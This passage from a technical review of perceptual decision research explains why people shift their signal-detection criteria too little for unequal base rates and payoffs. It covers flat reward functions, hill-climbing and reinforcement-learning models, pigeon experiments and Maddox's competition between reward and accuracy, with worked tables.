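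Murray and colleagues tested three graduate students who were used to such experiments. On each trial, a black spot and a white spot appeared one after the other in visual noise, and the student reported their order. Each student did 33 blocks of 300 trials, and in every block 50 trials exactly repeated the previous 50. The students answered the repeated trials more consistently than random answering allows. Murray and colleagues also compared published measurements of efficiency, which is the square of an observer's d′ divided by the square of an ideal observer's. With equal base rates and a d′ of 1, a micromatcher, who gives each answer with the probability that it is correct, is right 60% of the time instead of 69%, for an efficiency of about 27%. Human observers can exceed the highest efficiency possible under micromatching.

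The results for 22 undergraduates who did a single session were less decisive. Murray and colleagues found some evidence that these students were also more consistent than the model predicts, but did not rule out that beginners answer at random in the way it describes. Signals were equally likely throughout, so the experiments test how people turn odds into answers, not how they respond to base rates.

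People don't seem to match probabilities in less perceptual tasks either. In *Choice Strategies in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, White and Koehler had participants learn to diagnose imaginary patients from patterns of symptoms. They also asked participants to judge how probable each diagnosis was, and used these judgements to predict how often each person would choose each diagnosis under different strategies. Most participants appeared to choose the diagnosis they thought more probable every time.

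### Matching without trying to match

This leaves rate matching, which people may do without aiming for any particular rate. Suppose someone makes the criterion slightly stricter after each false alarm and more lenient, by the same amount, after each miss. The criterion will drift until the two errors are equally common, which is the condition for rate matching. Such a person would not stay at the optimum even if they started there. In the 25% task, the optimum produces 73 misses and only 16 or 17 false alarms, so the criterion would move back towards neutral.

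Several psychologists, including Dorfman and Biderman in 1971 and Thomas in 1973, developed models in which feedback moves the criterion from trial to trial. Busemeyer and Myung list Thomas's work among the explanations of conservative cutoff placement. The error-correcting rule above can also take payoffs into account if each step is proportional to the cost of the error. A three-to-one cost ratio then has the same effect as a three-to-one base rate. Scaling the steps this way is more plausible than Thomas and Legge's multiplier, but it doesn't explain why people respond less to payoffs than to base rates.

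An error-correcting learner also needs feedback to match, so the close fit for faces shown once is hard to attribute to this process unless the participants knew when they were wrong. Rate matching is a fair approximation for some groups who know the base rate, have equal payoffs and see fairly weak evidence. Even for these groups, the agreement could be a coincidence, because a matcher's criterion at these base rates lies about half a standard deviation from neutral, and someone who dislikes extreme criteria might well stop in the same place.

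## Flat reward functions and learning from feedback

People who stop short of the optimal criterion usually lose very little. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) found that the reward function, which plots expected payoff against criterion position, is nearly level for some distance around its peak. They reported that with symmetric payoffs, a criterion one standard deviation from the optimum costs about 10% of earnings or less at any sensitivity. (If a correct answer earns a cent and an error earns nothing, the exact loss peaks at about 12%, for a d′ a little below 2.) By their count, researchers had already rediscovered this kind of flatness perhaps a dozen times. They called payoffs "rather feeble" instructions because people lose little by ignoring them.

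### What the second half of the shift earns

Suppose that a task has 120 trials, half signal and half noise. A correct "no" earns 3 cents, a correct "yes" earns 1 cent and errors earn nothing. The optimal β is 3. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the expected earnings in cents are

60 × [3Φ(d′/2 + c) + Φ(d′/2 − c)]

The table gives the results for two levels of sensitivity. The last row is for someone who shifts their criterion one and a half times as far as is optimal.

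| Position of the criterion | c at d′ = 1 | Earnings | Loss | c at d′ = 2.16 | Earnings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 166 | 11.1% | 0 | 206 | 3.0% |
| Halfway | 0.55 | 182 | 2.3% | 0.25 | 211 | 0.7% |
| Optimal | 1.10 | 187 | 0 | 0.51 | 213 | 0 |
| Half as far again | 1.65 | 185 | 1.0% | 0.76 | 212 | 0.6% |

At d′ = 1, the first half of the shift earns 16 cents and the second half only 4. The second half adds little because the halfway and optimal criteria give different answers only when the evidence falls between them, which happens on about 18 of the 120 trials. When the evidence is close to the optimal criterion, "yes" and "no" also earn almost the same on average. Someone who always said "no" without looking at the stimulus would earn 180 cents, almost as much as the halfway observer.

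Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the loss from a poorly placed criterion ten times as large in cents but leaves the percentage loss unchanged. Winterfeldt and Edwards still recommended higher stakes as the most obvious remedy, because experimenters pay people in money.

### Flatness depends on the scale

Whether the reward function is flatter when the evidence is weak depends on how one measures the error. An observer who makes half the optimal shift in ln β loses 4.2 cents at d′ = 1 but only 1.5 cents at d′ = 2.16, where the task is easier. If the error is instead a criterion half a standard deviation short of the optimum, the loss is larger in the easier task, at 6.3 cents compared with 3.4 cents at d′ = 1.

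The reason is clearest for small errors. If f is the height of the signal distribution at the optimal criterion, then

loss ≈ ½ × 60 × f × d′ × (error in c)²

An error in ln β is d′ times the corresponding error in c, so the same loss is also

loss ≈ ½ × 60 × f × (error in ln β)² / d′

Here f is about one third at both levels of sensitivity. Raising d′ therefore sharpens the peak on the c scale and flattens it on the ln β scale. For these payoffs, the peak on the c scale is sharpest at a d′ of about 2.2. In easier tasks it flattens again because hardly any evidence falls near the criterion, which makes f very small.

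### Why people would stop on the near side

Flatness alone doesn't explain why people adjust too little. People who don't care about small losses could shift their criterion too little or too far, and Winterfeldt and Edwards thought that flat maxima might produce random errors, systematic errors or both. At d′ = 1, shifting the criterion by 150% of the optimal amount reduces expected reward less than half as much as shifting it by 50%. If people only wanted to avoid large losses, they should therefore tend to shift too far.

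The explanation therefore also has to specify where people start. If they start at the neutral criterion and move outward only while their earnings noticeably improve, they will stop before they reach the peak. Ackermann and Landy found that the slope at the neutral criterion predicts people's criteria, which fits a process that starts there.

Improvements near the peak are very hard to notice because earnings on a single trial have a standard deviation of about 1.3 cents. At d′ = 1, a person comparing total earnings would need about 700 trials at the neutral criterion and 700 at the halfway one before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Comparing the halfway and optimal criteria equally well would take about 12,000 trials at each. Someone who remembered the evidence and the right answer on every trial could calculate what both criteria would have earned on the same trials,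 but would still need about 1,700 trials.

### Hill climbing

Busemeyer and Myung (1992), in *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making*, turned this search into an explicit model. Their learner remembers the last two criteria, θ₁ and θ₂, and the payoffs that followed them, v₁ and v₂, where the subscript 1 marks the more recent trial. The learner first multiplies the change in payoff by the change in criterion:

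a = (v₁ − v₂) × (θ₁ − θ₂)

If the criterion went up and the payoff rose, or the criterion went down and the payoff fell, a is positive and the learner moves the criterion up. If the two changes went in opposite directions, a is negative and the learner moves it down. The new criterion is

θ = θ₁ + λ × m(a) + (1 − λ) × ε

The function m limits the step size, and its simplest form makes every step the same length. The term ε is a move in a random direction, which makes the learner less likely to get stuck on a minor peak. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two kinds of move.

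Where the reward function is flat, the difference between two successive payoffs is almost entirely due to chance, so the direction of the next step is nearly random. The model therefore predicts very slow learning, but not a permanent shortfall, because Myung proved in 1990 that the average criterion converges to the optimum under certain conditions on the learning rate and the payoffs. Explaining why practised people still fall short requires a further assumption, either that they stop searching or that they have had far too few trials.

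Busemeyer and Myung tested the model on 36 students who played physicians. On each of 150 trials, a student chose a cutoff for a medical test score, and a computer used it to classify 1, 3 or 15 patients and reported the payoff. The two patient groups' scores were 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the optimal cutoff was about 0.9 standard deviations from neutral. The reward function was so flat that Busemeyer and Myung counted any cutoff on the correct side of neutral as in the right region.

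Each student worked under two sets of payoffs with the same optimal criterion. In both sets, one error lost 600 points in total, counting the gain forgone, and the other lost 150. In the first set, the answer that students should have favoured also brought the larger gain, 200 points against 50. In the second set, it brought the smaller gain, 50 points against 100. A learner that corrects errors in proportion to their total loss would learn equally fast from both sets. A hill climber that sees only one patient per trial would learn more slowly from the second set, because the larger gains come from the answer it should favour less.

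The table gives the proportion of cutoffs on the correct side over the last 100 trials.

| Patients per trial | Payoffs | Predicted by hill climbing | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First set | 58% | 63% |
| 1 | Second set | 51% | 39% |
| 3 | First set | 73% | 91% |
| 3 | Second set | 61% | 84% |
| 15 | First set | 90% | 87% |
| 15 | Second set | 90% | 94% |

With one patient per trial, the payoffs affected students' cutoffs as hill climbing predicts, and under the second set of payoffs the cutoffs drifted to the wrong side of neutral. With 15 patients, much of the luck averaged out and nearly all the cutoffs were on the correct side. With three patients, students learned faster than the model. They knew the two distributions, so some of them may have worked out a better cutoff by reasoning.

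Students' responses to changes in payoff support hill climbing more directly. When the two kinds of error had been equally common and a student had just lowered the cutoff, the next change was upward 74% of the time if the payoff had fallen and 54% of the time if it had risen. After a student had raised the cutoff, the next change was upward 39% of the time if the payoff had fallen and 49% if it had risen. A pure error-correcting learner would not react to the change in payoff. However, being on the correct side of neutral is a lenient standard, because a student could meet it on every trial while making a tenth of the optimal shift.

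### Cutoff reinforcement learning

Erev (1998), in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, proposed a learner who chooses among a range of possible criteria instead of moving a single one. Each criterion has a number called a propensity. On every trial the learner picks a criterion with probability proportional to its propensity, answers accordingly and receives a payoff. The learner then subtracts a reference point, which follows recent earnings, from the payoff and adds the result to the propensity of the criterion just used. Neighbouring criteria get a share of this reinforcement, and all propensities decay slightly through forgetting.

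A simplified version of the model, without the reference point, the sharing or the forgetting, shows why such a learner is slow. In the task at d′ = 1, the optimal criterion earns only about 12% more than the neutral one, so its propensity grows only slightly faster. Suppose the two criteria start out equally likely and the initial propensities of all criteria sum to ten trials' earnings. After 600 trials, the learner is about 1.6 times as likely to use the optimal criterion as the neutral one. After 6,000 trials, it is still only about 2.1 times as likely. The reference point speeds up learning by removing the part of the payoff common to all criteria.

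This learner changes quickly at first, when each payoff is large relative to the propensities, then more and more slowly. A hill climber's average criterion eventually reaches the optimum, but Erev's learner can keep using a wide range of criteria for thousands of trials. If the initial propensities are centred on neutral, its average criterion stays between neutral and optimal for a long time. Its criterion also varies from trial to trial, which would make the shift look even smaller than it is when the criterion is calculated from hit and false-alarm rates.

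### Eight observers at two levels of sensitivity

Maddox's laboratory at the University of Texas published a direct test of the flat-maximum account in 2001. Eight observers saw a dot on each trial and judged from its position which of two categories it came from. The distance between the categories gave a d′ of 1 in half the sessions and 2.16 in the other half. The reward function on the c scale curves about twice as sharply at a d′ of 2.16, so observers who stop adjusting their criterion where the function is nearly flat should end up closer to the optimum in those sessions.

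Observers first practised with equal base rates and payoffs until their accuracy was within two percentage points of the best possible. They then completed five conditions at each level of sensitivity. Each condition had four blocks of 120 trials with feedback on every trial, followed by one block without feedback. In the payoff condition, a correct answer earned 3 cents in one category and 1 cent in the other. In the base-rate condition, one category was three times as common as the other, and every correct answer earned 2 cents. The other three conditions combined unequal base rates with unequal payoffs.

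The table gives the eight observers' median β, calculated here from each person's published estimates. Throughout the table, a β above 1 favours the same category.

| Condition | Optimal β | Median β at d′ = 1 | Median β at d′ = 2.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates 3:1 | 3 | 2.39 | 2.77 |
| Payoffs 3:1 | 3 | 1.42 | 2.26 |
| Base rates 3:1, payoffs 3:1 | 9 | 3.13 | 5.15 |
| Base rates 3:1, payoffs 1:3 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
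| Base rates 1:3, payoffs 3:1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

At the higher sensitivity, observers earned a larger percentage of the maximum and set c closer to its optimum. Both measures would have improved even if observers had made the same share of the optimal shift in ln β at both levels. An observer who always makes half the optimal shift earns 97.7% of the maximum at d′ = 1 and 99.3% at d′ = 2.16. But the median share of the shift also rose, from 79% to 93% for base rates and from 32% to 74% for payoffs. The researchers point out that much of the earlier work used a d′ of 1 and may therefore have made people look worse than they are.

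They also tested a stricter version of the account, in which each observer moves the criterion until the slope of the reward function falls to a fixed value that is the same at both levels of sensitivity. This model fitted better than one with the same criterion at both levels for six of the eight observers, and it accounted for about 94% of the variance on average.

The medians fit a fixed stopping slope less well. In the payoff condition at d′ = 1, the median observer stopped where moving the criterion further would still have earned about 26 cents per standard deviation over 120 trials. At d′ = 2.16, the slope at neutral is about 27, so someone who stopped at a slope of 26 would hardly have left neutral. Yet the median observer moved three quarters of the way to the optimal criterion and stopped at a slope of about 6. Individual estimates in the payoff condition ranged from 0.67 to 8.85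 at d′ = 1, so the medians are rough, but the discrepancy is large. Better evidence seems to help people for some reason other than a fixed stopping threshold.

The researchers considered another explanation, that people do better when they can be more accurate and earn more money. To separate the two explanations, they proposed adding a third level of sensitivity, d′ = 3, where people can earn more than at d′ = 2 but the reward function has a less sharp peak on the c scale. The flat-maximum account predicts that people will be closest to the optimum at d′ = 2, and the alternative predicts that they will be closest at d′ = 3.

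In the dot task, flatness can't explain why the same observers responded less to payoffs than to base rates. With 90 trials from one category and 30 from the other, each worth 2 cents, a perfect performer would earn 180 cents from the first category and 60 from the second. The amounts are the same with 60 trials from each category, worth 3 cents and 1 cent. The two reward functions are therefore identical at every criterion, and a learner who followed only the earnings would treat them alike. Winterfeldt and Edwards had suggested that differences in flatness might explain the same gap in a 1966 experiment by Ulehla and Schmaltz, but the dot task had no such differences. The researchers attributed its gap to observers wanting to be right as well as to earn money.

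### When base rates and payoffs conflict

In the last two conditions, the more common category paid less, and the effects of base rates and payoffs cancelled exactly, so the neutral criterion was optimal. But in 27 of the 32 cases (eight observers, two conditions, two levels of sensitivity), the estimated criterion favoured the more common category, as expected if people give payoffs less weight than base rates. The observers' criteria were still closer to the optimum than in the other three conditions, because two inadequate adjustments in opposite directions largely cancel.

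The medians in these conditions also suggest that people roughly add the two influences together, as the ideal observer does. At d′ = 1, the median ln β was 0.87 for base rates alone and 0.35 for payoffs alone. Their sum corresponds to a β of 3.4 for the condition where both favoured the same category, and the observed median was 3.13. Subtracting one from the other corresponds to a β of 1.68 or 0.59 for the two conditions where base rates and payoffs conflicted, and the observed medians were 1.58 and 0.67.

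Additivity describes a group's typical criterion fairly well but does not reliably predict an individual's. The researchers compared a model in which each person's criteria had to add up with models that let one or more of the combined conditions depart from the sum. When they tested only the condition where both influences pointed the same way, allowing this departure made no significant difference in 11 of 16 cases. When they included the conflicting conditions, additivity failed in 12 of 24 cases at d′ = 1 and in 11 of 24 at d′ = 2.16. It had failed in only 3 of 12 cases in an earlier experiment by Maddox and Bohil, possibly because those observers had much more practice with each influence separately.

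### A shortfall that grows as contrast falls

A much larger experiment, reported in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues, 2025), varied the quality of the evidence within each block of trials. It tested the idea that autistic people use prior knowledge less than others do. Thirty-four autistic and 49 non-autistic adults judged which of two categories a briefly flashed striped patch came from. The categories' average tilts were 8 degrees apart, and tilts within each category had a standard deviation of 5 degrees, so even someone who saw every tilt perfectly could have been correct on only about 80% of trials. The patch appeared at one of seven contrasts, chosen at random on each trial. One category made up 25%, 50% or 75% of a block, and participants knew the percentage. When they were occasionally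 asked to bet on the next trial, they put more money on the more common category.

Both groups shifted their criteria further at low contrast, as they should have. But the lower the contrast, the further their criteria were from the optimal ones. The groups did not differ in this distance, and the Bayes factor of 0.07 favoured no difference.

The formula c = ln β / d′ would produce the growing distance even if people coped with base rates just as well when they could see less. If someone makes half of the optimal shift in ln β at every contrast, their β stays the same, but with base rates of three to one their criterion falls short of the optimum by 0.37 at d′ = 1.5, 1.10 at d′ = 0.5 and 5.5 at d′ = 0.1.

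When d′ is close to zero, the optimal c also becomes too extreme to measure. At d′ = 0.1, the optimal c is 11, and an observer who always gave the more common answer would be practically optimal. But researchers can't convert rates of 0% or 100% into z-values, so they usually count half an error where there were none. With that correction and about 46 trials per contrast in each block, this observer's c would come out at about 1.9, an apparent shortfall of 9 standard deviations. Even a real shortfall of that size would barely reduce accuracy, since a criterion of 2 gives 74.1% correct answers at d′ = 0.1 and the optimum gives 75%. Fazioli and colleagues excluded participants with errors above 50 from this analysis. With these base rates, errors that large can occur only when the estimated d′ is within about 0.02 of zero, which is so close that the optimum has no practical meaning.

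The growth in the criterion shift is better evidence, because the formula doesn't guarantee it. Since c is measured in standard deviations, the additional blur at low contrast would have made c smaller if participants had kept the same boundary in degrees, so they must have moved the boundary outward. In Layher and colleagues' memory experiments, by contrast, people hardly adjusted their criteria to the quality of the evidence. This may be because participants who viewed the patches could see how faint each patch was, whereas people may find it harder to judge how well they have learned a set of faces.

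A second experiment tested 34 autistic and 44 non-autistic adults with one narrow and one broad category of tilts, so the best boundaries depended on how blurred the patch looked. Participants moved their boundaries outward as contrast fell, and again ended up further from the optimum at low contrast. The base rates were equal, so difficulty in using them can't explain that result.

### Pigeons that climb too fast

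If a flat reward function prevented learners from finding the optimum, it should also prevent animals from finding it. In *Adaptive Criterion Setting in Perceptual Decision Making*, Stüttgen, Yildiz and Güntürkün trained six pigeons to peck one key for three light shades of grey and another for three dark ones. Correct pecks on either key were at first equally likely to bring food, but not certain to. The researchers then made correct pecks on one key two or three times as likely to bring food as those on the other, and later reversed the advantage. Each unequal schedule lasted about 15 sessions of up to 300 trials.

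After a change, the pigeons at first favoured the more rewarding key too strongly, then moved back towards neutral over several sessions. Under the unequal schedules, five of the six came close to the optimal criterion, within about 0.3 on the fitted model's decision axis. The sixth went well past the optimum when one answer was three times as likely to bring food, and often pecked only that key. Stüttgen and colleagues note that many earlier animal studies also found near-optimal behaviour, including work on monkeys by Feng, Holmes, Rorie and Newsome (2009).

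The pigeons' path is hard to explain by hill climbing from a neutral criterion, which should approach the optimum gradually from the neutral side. Their overall food intake also changed far too little to guide such fast adjustments. Stüttgen and colleagues propose that the birds learned how likely each key was to bring food for a given perceived brightness, and chose accordingly.

A learner of this kind largely avoids the plateau. In the payoff task at d′ = 1, when the evidence lies exactly at the halfway criterion, the better-paid answer is worth 1.10 cents on average and the other answer 0.63 cents. That difference is large for someone who compares the two answers to the same stimulus, but it has little effect on total earnings because so few trials are affected. The pigeons saw each of the six greys about 50 times per session, so they had many chances to make this comparison. Observers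 in the dot experiment judged a set of 120 dots in each session and saw each dot only four times with feedback. The pigeons were also hungry and had thousands of trials with each schedule, so species was not the only difference between them and the human volunteers.

### Setting the criterion openly

Norton and colleagues studied what people learn from feedback when base rates keep changing. Eleven observers judged whether a tilted ellipse belonged to category A or B, with a d′ of about 1.5. Every 80 to 120 trials, the probability of category A jumped without warning to another value between 20% and 80%. In the covert task, observers saw the ellipse and named its category. In the overt task, they first rotated a line to show where they would divide the categories, and then saw the ellipse. They got feedback on every trial in both tasks.

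The researchers compared a range of learning models. In one, the observer never estimates the base rate and moves the criterion towards the evidence after each error. This model resembles the error-correcting rule that produces probability matching, and it fitted worse than a model in which observers estimate the probability of category A from recent trials and then average that estimate with 50%:

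probability used = w × estimate + (1 − w) × 0.5

The averaging model fitted about as well as one in which observers look for sudden changes but have mistaken beliefs about them. Norton and colleagues prefer the averaging model because it is simpler.

The weight w averaged 0.58 in the covert task and 0.74 in the overt task (p = 0.03), so observers under-adjusted less when they set the criterion openly. If an observer correctly estimates a probability of 80%, a weight of 0.58 reduces it to 67%, which produces 52% of the optimal shift in ln β. A weight of 0.74 reduces it to 72% and produces 69% of the optimal shift. This bias towards even odds lowers accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points in the covert task and 0.6 in the overt one.

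The observers' base-rate estimates also gave most of the weight to roughly the last five trials, although the base rate stayed the same for about a hundred. An estimate based on so few trials is unreliable, so it makes sense to pull it towards 50%. The observers' real mistake may have been forgetting too quickly, and the bias towards 50% may have partly corrected for it.

The two tasks used the same categories and base rates, so flat rewards don't explain why their results differed. Trial-to-trial variation in the criterion could explain part of the difference, since it distorts mainly the covert measure. The overt task may also have made people think about the base rate more deliberately. The weights in the two tasks correlated at only 0.16 across the 11 observers, so those who under-adjusted most in one task did not reliably do so in the other.

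## Competition between earning the most and being right

Flat reward functions can explain why people shift their criterion less than is optimal, but not why they usually shift it less for payoffs than for base rates. In Bohil and Maddox's dot task, the reward functions for the two were identical, yet observers responded much less to payoffs than to base rates.

In 1998, Maddox and Bohil suggested that this kind of gap arises because people want to be right as well as to earn money, even when the experimenter tells them to earn as much as possible and pays them accordingly. They called this the competition between reward and accuracy, or COBRA.

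If only the base rates are unequal, every correct answer earns the same, so the criterion that earns the most also gives the most correct answers. If only the payoffs are unequal, the neutral criterion gives the most correct answers, so people can earn more only by shifting away from it and making more errors.

### What the best-paying criterion costs in accuracy

The table is for the earlier task, which has 120 trials, half from each category. A correct answer earns 3 cents in one category and 1 cent in the other.

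| d′ | Criterion | Correct, 3-cent category | Correct, 1-cent category | Accuracy | Earnings (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | 41.5 | 41.5 | 69% | 166 |
| 1 | Optimal | 56.7 | 16.5 | 61% | 187 |
| 2.16 | Neutral | 51.6 | 51.6 | 86% | 206 |
| 2.16 | Optimal | 56.6 | 43.0 | 83% | 213 |

At d′ = 1, the ideal observer gives up 25 correct answers worth 1 cent each for 15 worth 3 cents each, and gets almost three quarters of the 1-cent category wrong. With base rates of three to one and equal payoffs, the same shift in criterion would raise accuracy from 69% to 78%.

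With these payoffs, the loss of accuracy peaks at about 9.5 percentage points when d′ is about 0.65, not when the evidence is weakest. At d′ = 0.13 the loss is less than 3 points, because even a neutral observer is right only 53% of the time.

### A weighted average of two criteria

Maddox and Bohil's model assumes that people compromise between the criterion that maximises accuracy and the one they believe pays best:

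c = w × c(accuracy) + (1 − w) × c(reward)

The weight w ranges from 0, for someone who cares only about earnings, to 1, for someone who cares only about being right. When payoffs are unequal and base rates are equal, c(accuracy) is 0, so the formula reduces to (1 − w) × c(reward).

Published criteria can be used to estimate w. In Bohil and Maddox's payoff condition at d′ = 1, the median β was 1.42 and the optimum was 3. If observers knew the best-paying criterion, w was 1 − ln 1.42 / ln 3, or 0.68. But the same observers also set β below the optimum when base rates were unequal, where accuracy and earnings don't conflict, so they probably underestimated the best-paying criterion too. Using their median β for unequal base rates, 2.39, as their estimate of that criterion lowers w to 0.60. At d′ = 2.16, the same two calculations give 0.26 and 0.20.

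These weights only describe the gap between the two conditions, so they are not evidence that a wish to be right causes it. Getting that evidence requires an experiment that changes how much people care about accuracy while keeping the payoffs the same.

### Comparing people with an ideal observer

In most experiments of this kind, feedback shows people how many points they earned on the trial and how many the correct answer would have earned. Maddox's laboratory suspected that this encourages people to aim for accuracy. The feedback compares them with someone who is never wrong. That person would earn 240 points in the 120 trials above, while even the ideal observer would average only 187 at d′ = 1.

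The researchers therefore tried a second display, which replaced the perfect performer's points with those of the ideal observer. When the evidence was misleading, the ideal observer also answered wrongly, and the display showed that it had earned nothing. The first display can be called correct-answer feedback and the second ideal-observer feedback.

If people shift too little because they dislike being wrong, seeing the ideal observer make errors should help them accept their own. Ideal-observer feedback should therefore improve their criteria when payoffs are unequal. It should help more at d′ = 1, where the criterion that earns the most lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, than at d′ = 2.2, where it lowers accuracy by 3.

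In the first test, published in 2001, 140 students diagnosed imaginary patients with one of two made-up diseases. The height of a bar on the screen represented a medical test result. Students first practised with equal payoffs until their accuracy was within 2% of the best possible, so that they knew the distributions. They then did three blocks of 120 trials with three-to-one payoffs and feedback, followed by a block without feedback.

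Over the whole experiment, students earned 90.6% of the ideal observer's points with ideal-observer feedback and 88.7% with correct-answer feedback, which was not a significant difference. But the difference grew with practice and was significant in the last block, after feedback had stopped. In a second experiment, eight people received both kinds of feedback. Ideal-observer feedback brought their criteria significantly closer to the optimum at d′ = 1 but not at d′ = 2.2.

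A longer experiment in 2003 produced the same pattern. Eight observers each completed 16 sessions that varied the feedback, d′ and the payoffs, always with an optimal β of 3. The table averages their published criteria over all the payoff schemes.

| d′ | Optimal c | Shortfall, correct-answer feedback | Shortfall, ideal-observer feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

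At d′ = 1, observers made about 14% of the optimal shift with correct-answer feedback and 47% with ideal-observer feedback. At d′ = 2.2, they made about half of the optimal shift with either kind of feedback. In fits of the weighted average, the mean weight on accuracy was 0.60 for correct-answer feedback and 0.46 for ideal-observer feedback.

Bohil, Wismer and colleagues (2015), in *Best-Classifier Feedback In Diagnostic Classification Training*, extended the method to complex real-world stimuli. Nobody knows how the evidence from such stimuli is distributed, so nobody can calculate the theoretically optimal responses. The researchers used a "best classifier" as the standard instead. People's β moved closer to the best-paying value, and they earned more points while becoming slightly less accurate. The drop in accuracy suggests that they changed their criterion rather than simply becoming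 better at telling the categories apart.

A simpler explanation for all these improvements is that observers learned to copy the ideal observer's answers without caring any less about accuracy. In the 2003 experiment, they could work out those answers on every trial, because the display named the patient's true disease and the ideal observer's points showed whether its answer had been right. If so, ideal-observer feedback should help just as much when base rates are unequal, whereas COBRA predicts no benefit there.

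### Matching and equal use of the two answers

Two rival hypotheses also predict that ideal-observer feedback will help when base rates are unequal. Under one, people compromise between earning the most and giving each answer as often as it is correct. Under the other, they compromise between earning the most and giving both answers equally often. Under either hypothesis, the feedback would help by getting people to drop that habit rather than a concern with accuracy.

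When payoffs are unequal but base rates are equal, all three hypotheses predict that the criterion is pulled towards β = 1, so experiments that vary only payoffs can't distinguish them. With base rates of three to one and d′ = 1, they predict a pull towards β = 3 for maximizing accuracy, 1.61 for matching, and about 0.77 for giving the two answers equally often.

In 1998, Maddox and Bohil rejected matching because criteria came closer to the optimum as d′ rose from 1 to 2.2, whereas they thought matching predicted no change. This argument is weak for base rates, because people who match their response rates to the base rates also get closer to the optimum as d′ rises.

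To test the alternatives, the laboratory gave 40 people the diagnosis task with base rates of three to one and equal payoffs. People with correct-answer feedback fell short of the optimum by an average of 0.37 over the last two blocks, and people with ideal-observer feedback by 0.36. These similar shortfalls fit COBRA and count against the idea that people just copied the ideal answers.

The result is weaker evidence against matching, which predicts only a small difference. Suppose an observer at d′ = 1 estimates the best-paying criterion at 0.87, as the median observer in the dot task appeared to do. Lowering w from 0.60 to 0.46 would then move the criterion by 0.16 if the competing aim is to give both answers equally often, but by only about 0.05 if it is to match. Ten people in each combination of feedback and d′ are too few to detect a difference of 0.05 reliably.

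A 2005 experiment gave the same people unequal payoffs in some sessions and unequal base rates in others. It also compared feedback on every trial with combined feedback after every fifth trial, which did not reveal the correct diseases. Six people took part, but the researchers excluded one who often kept giving the same answer or answered at random. The table gives the average distance between the other five people's criteria and the optimum, calculated from the published estimates.

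| d′ and timing of feedback | Payoffs, correct-answer | Payoffs, ideal-observer | Base rates, correct-answer | Base rates, ideal-observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, every trial | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 1, every fifth trial | 1.52 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| 2.2, every trial | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.2, every fifth trial | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

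On average, ideal-observer feedback improved criteria for payoffs but not for base rates, as COBRA predicts. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.001), although the improvement for payoffs alone was not quite significant (p = 0.07). When each observer and block is counted separately, the criterion was closer to optimal with ideal-observer feedback in 75% of the payoff comparisons and 48% of the base-rate comparisons.

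The first row of the table fits COBRA less well. At d′ = 1 with feedback on every trial, ideal-observer feedback improved the criteria by 0.24 for payoffs and 0.25 for base rates, with four of the five observers improving in each case. COBRA predicts no improvement for base rates, but people who copied the ideal answers would improve in both conditions. With five observers, this could easily be chance, and the larger group of 40 showed no such benefit. Still, the overall result depends heavily on the sessions with delayed feedback or easier categories.

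The researchers also fitted all three hypotheses to each observer's data from all 16 sessions. The accuracy version fitted best for four observers and the matching version for the fifth. The matching version predicted too small a benefit for payoffs and a benefit for base rates that did not appear on average. The equal-use version predicted no benefit for either. Even the accuracy version predicted smaller shortfalls for base rates than the observers had.

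Ido Erev suggested another explanation for the effect of feedback. Since nobody can match a perfect performer, people given correct-answer feedback keep seeing that they fell short, and they may keep moving their criterion in response. When the laboratory compared the two ideas on the 2003 data, changes in the accuracy weight explained the results better than changes in criterion variability for six of the eight observers. For five of the eight, allowing variability to change as well improved the fit. Correct-answer feedback may therefore make people's criteria more variable as well as lead them to give accuracy more weight.

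### Maddox's combined theory

COBRA can't explain why people shift their criteria too little when only base rates are unequal, because the same criterion then maximizes both accuracy and earnings. Maddox (2002), in *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization*, reviewed a series of the laboratory's studies and concluded that people's criteria are nearly optimal with unequal base rates but not with equivalent unequal payoffs. The resulting theory combines COBRA with the flat reward function.

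In the theory, people first estimate the best-paying criterion by moving out from neutral until the slope of the reward function falls to a fixed value, which is the same in every condition. They then average this estimate with the most accurate criterion, using the weight w.

In the dot task at d′ = 1, the median β for base rates was 2.39, which corresponds to a c of 0.87 and a slope of about 5.7 cents per standard deviation over 120 trials. With payoffs of three to one, the observer reaches the same estimate, but a weight of 0.60 on accuracy moves the criterion back to 0.35, where β is 1.42. These two β values fix both the slope and the weight, so the theory can predict the other two medians.

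| Condition | β predicted | Median β observed |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, base rates 3:1 | 2.39 (used to set the slope) | 2.39 |
| d′ = 1, payoffs 3:1 | 1.42 (used to set the weight) | 1.42 |
| d′ = 2.16, base rates 3:1 | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| d′ = 2.16, payoffs 3:1 | 1.40 | 2.26 |

The prediction for payoffs at d′ = 2.16 is far too low. The theory can fit this result only if accuracy gets less weight when the categories are easier to tell apart. The 2003 experiment gives some independent support for this, since its fitted weights averaged 0.62 at d′ = 1 and 0.44 at d′ = 2.2. It would also make sense for people to be more willing to shift their criterion when shifting loses them less accuracy. But a weight that changes with the task makes the theory more flexible and therefore harder to test.

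Each part of the theory explains findings that the other can't. The theory would predict full adjustment to base rates without the flat reward function, and equal adjustment to base rates and payoffs with identical reward functions if people had no wish to be right. The two parts also correspond to different effects of feedback in the 2005 experiment. Delaying feedback made criteria worse for both base rates and payoffs, and for four of the five observers, this was due to a poorer estimate of the best-paying criterion in the best version of the model. The type of feedback mainly affected the weight people gave to accuracy.

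Model comparisons also favoured the combination, especially after practice. For the eight people who worked under both kinds of feedback in the 2001 study, models with only the flat reward function fitted best in 9 of 16 cases during the first two blocks, but the combined models fitted best in 12 of 16 during the last two. In the 2003 study, a combined model fitted best for all eight observers. These comparisons show that both parts improve the fit, but because the competing models came from the same laboratory, they don't rule out other theories that could do as well.

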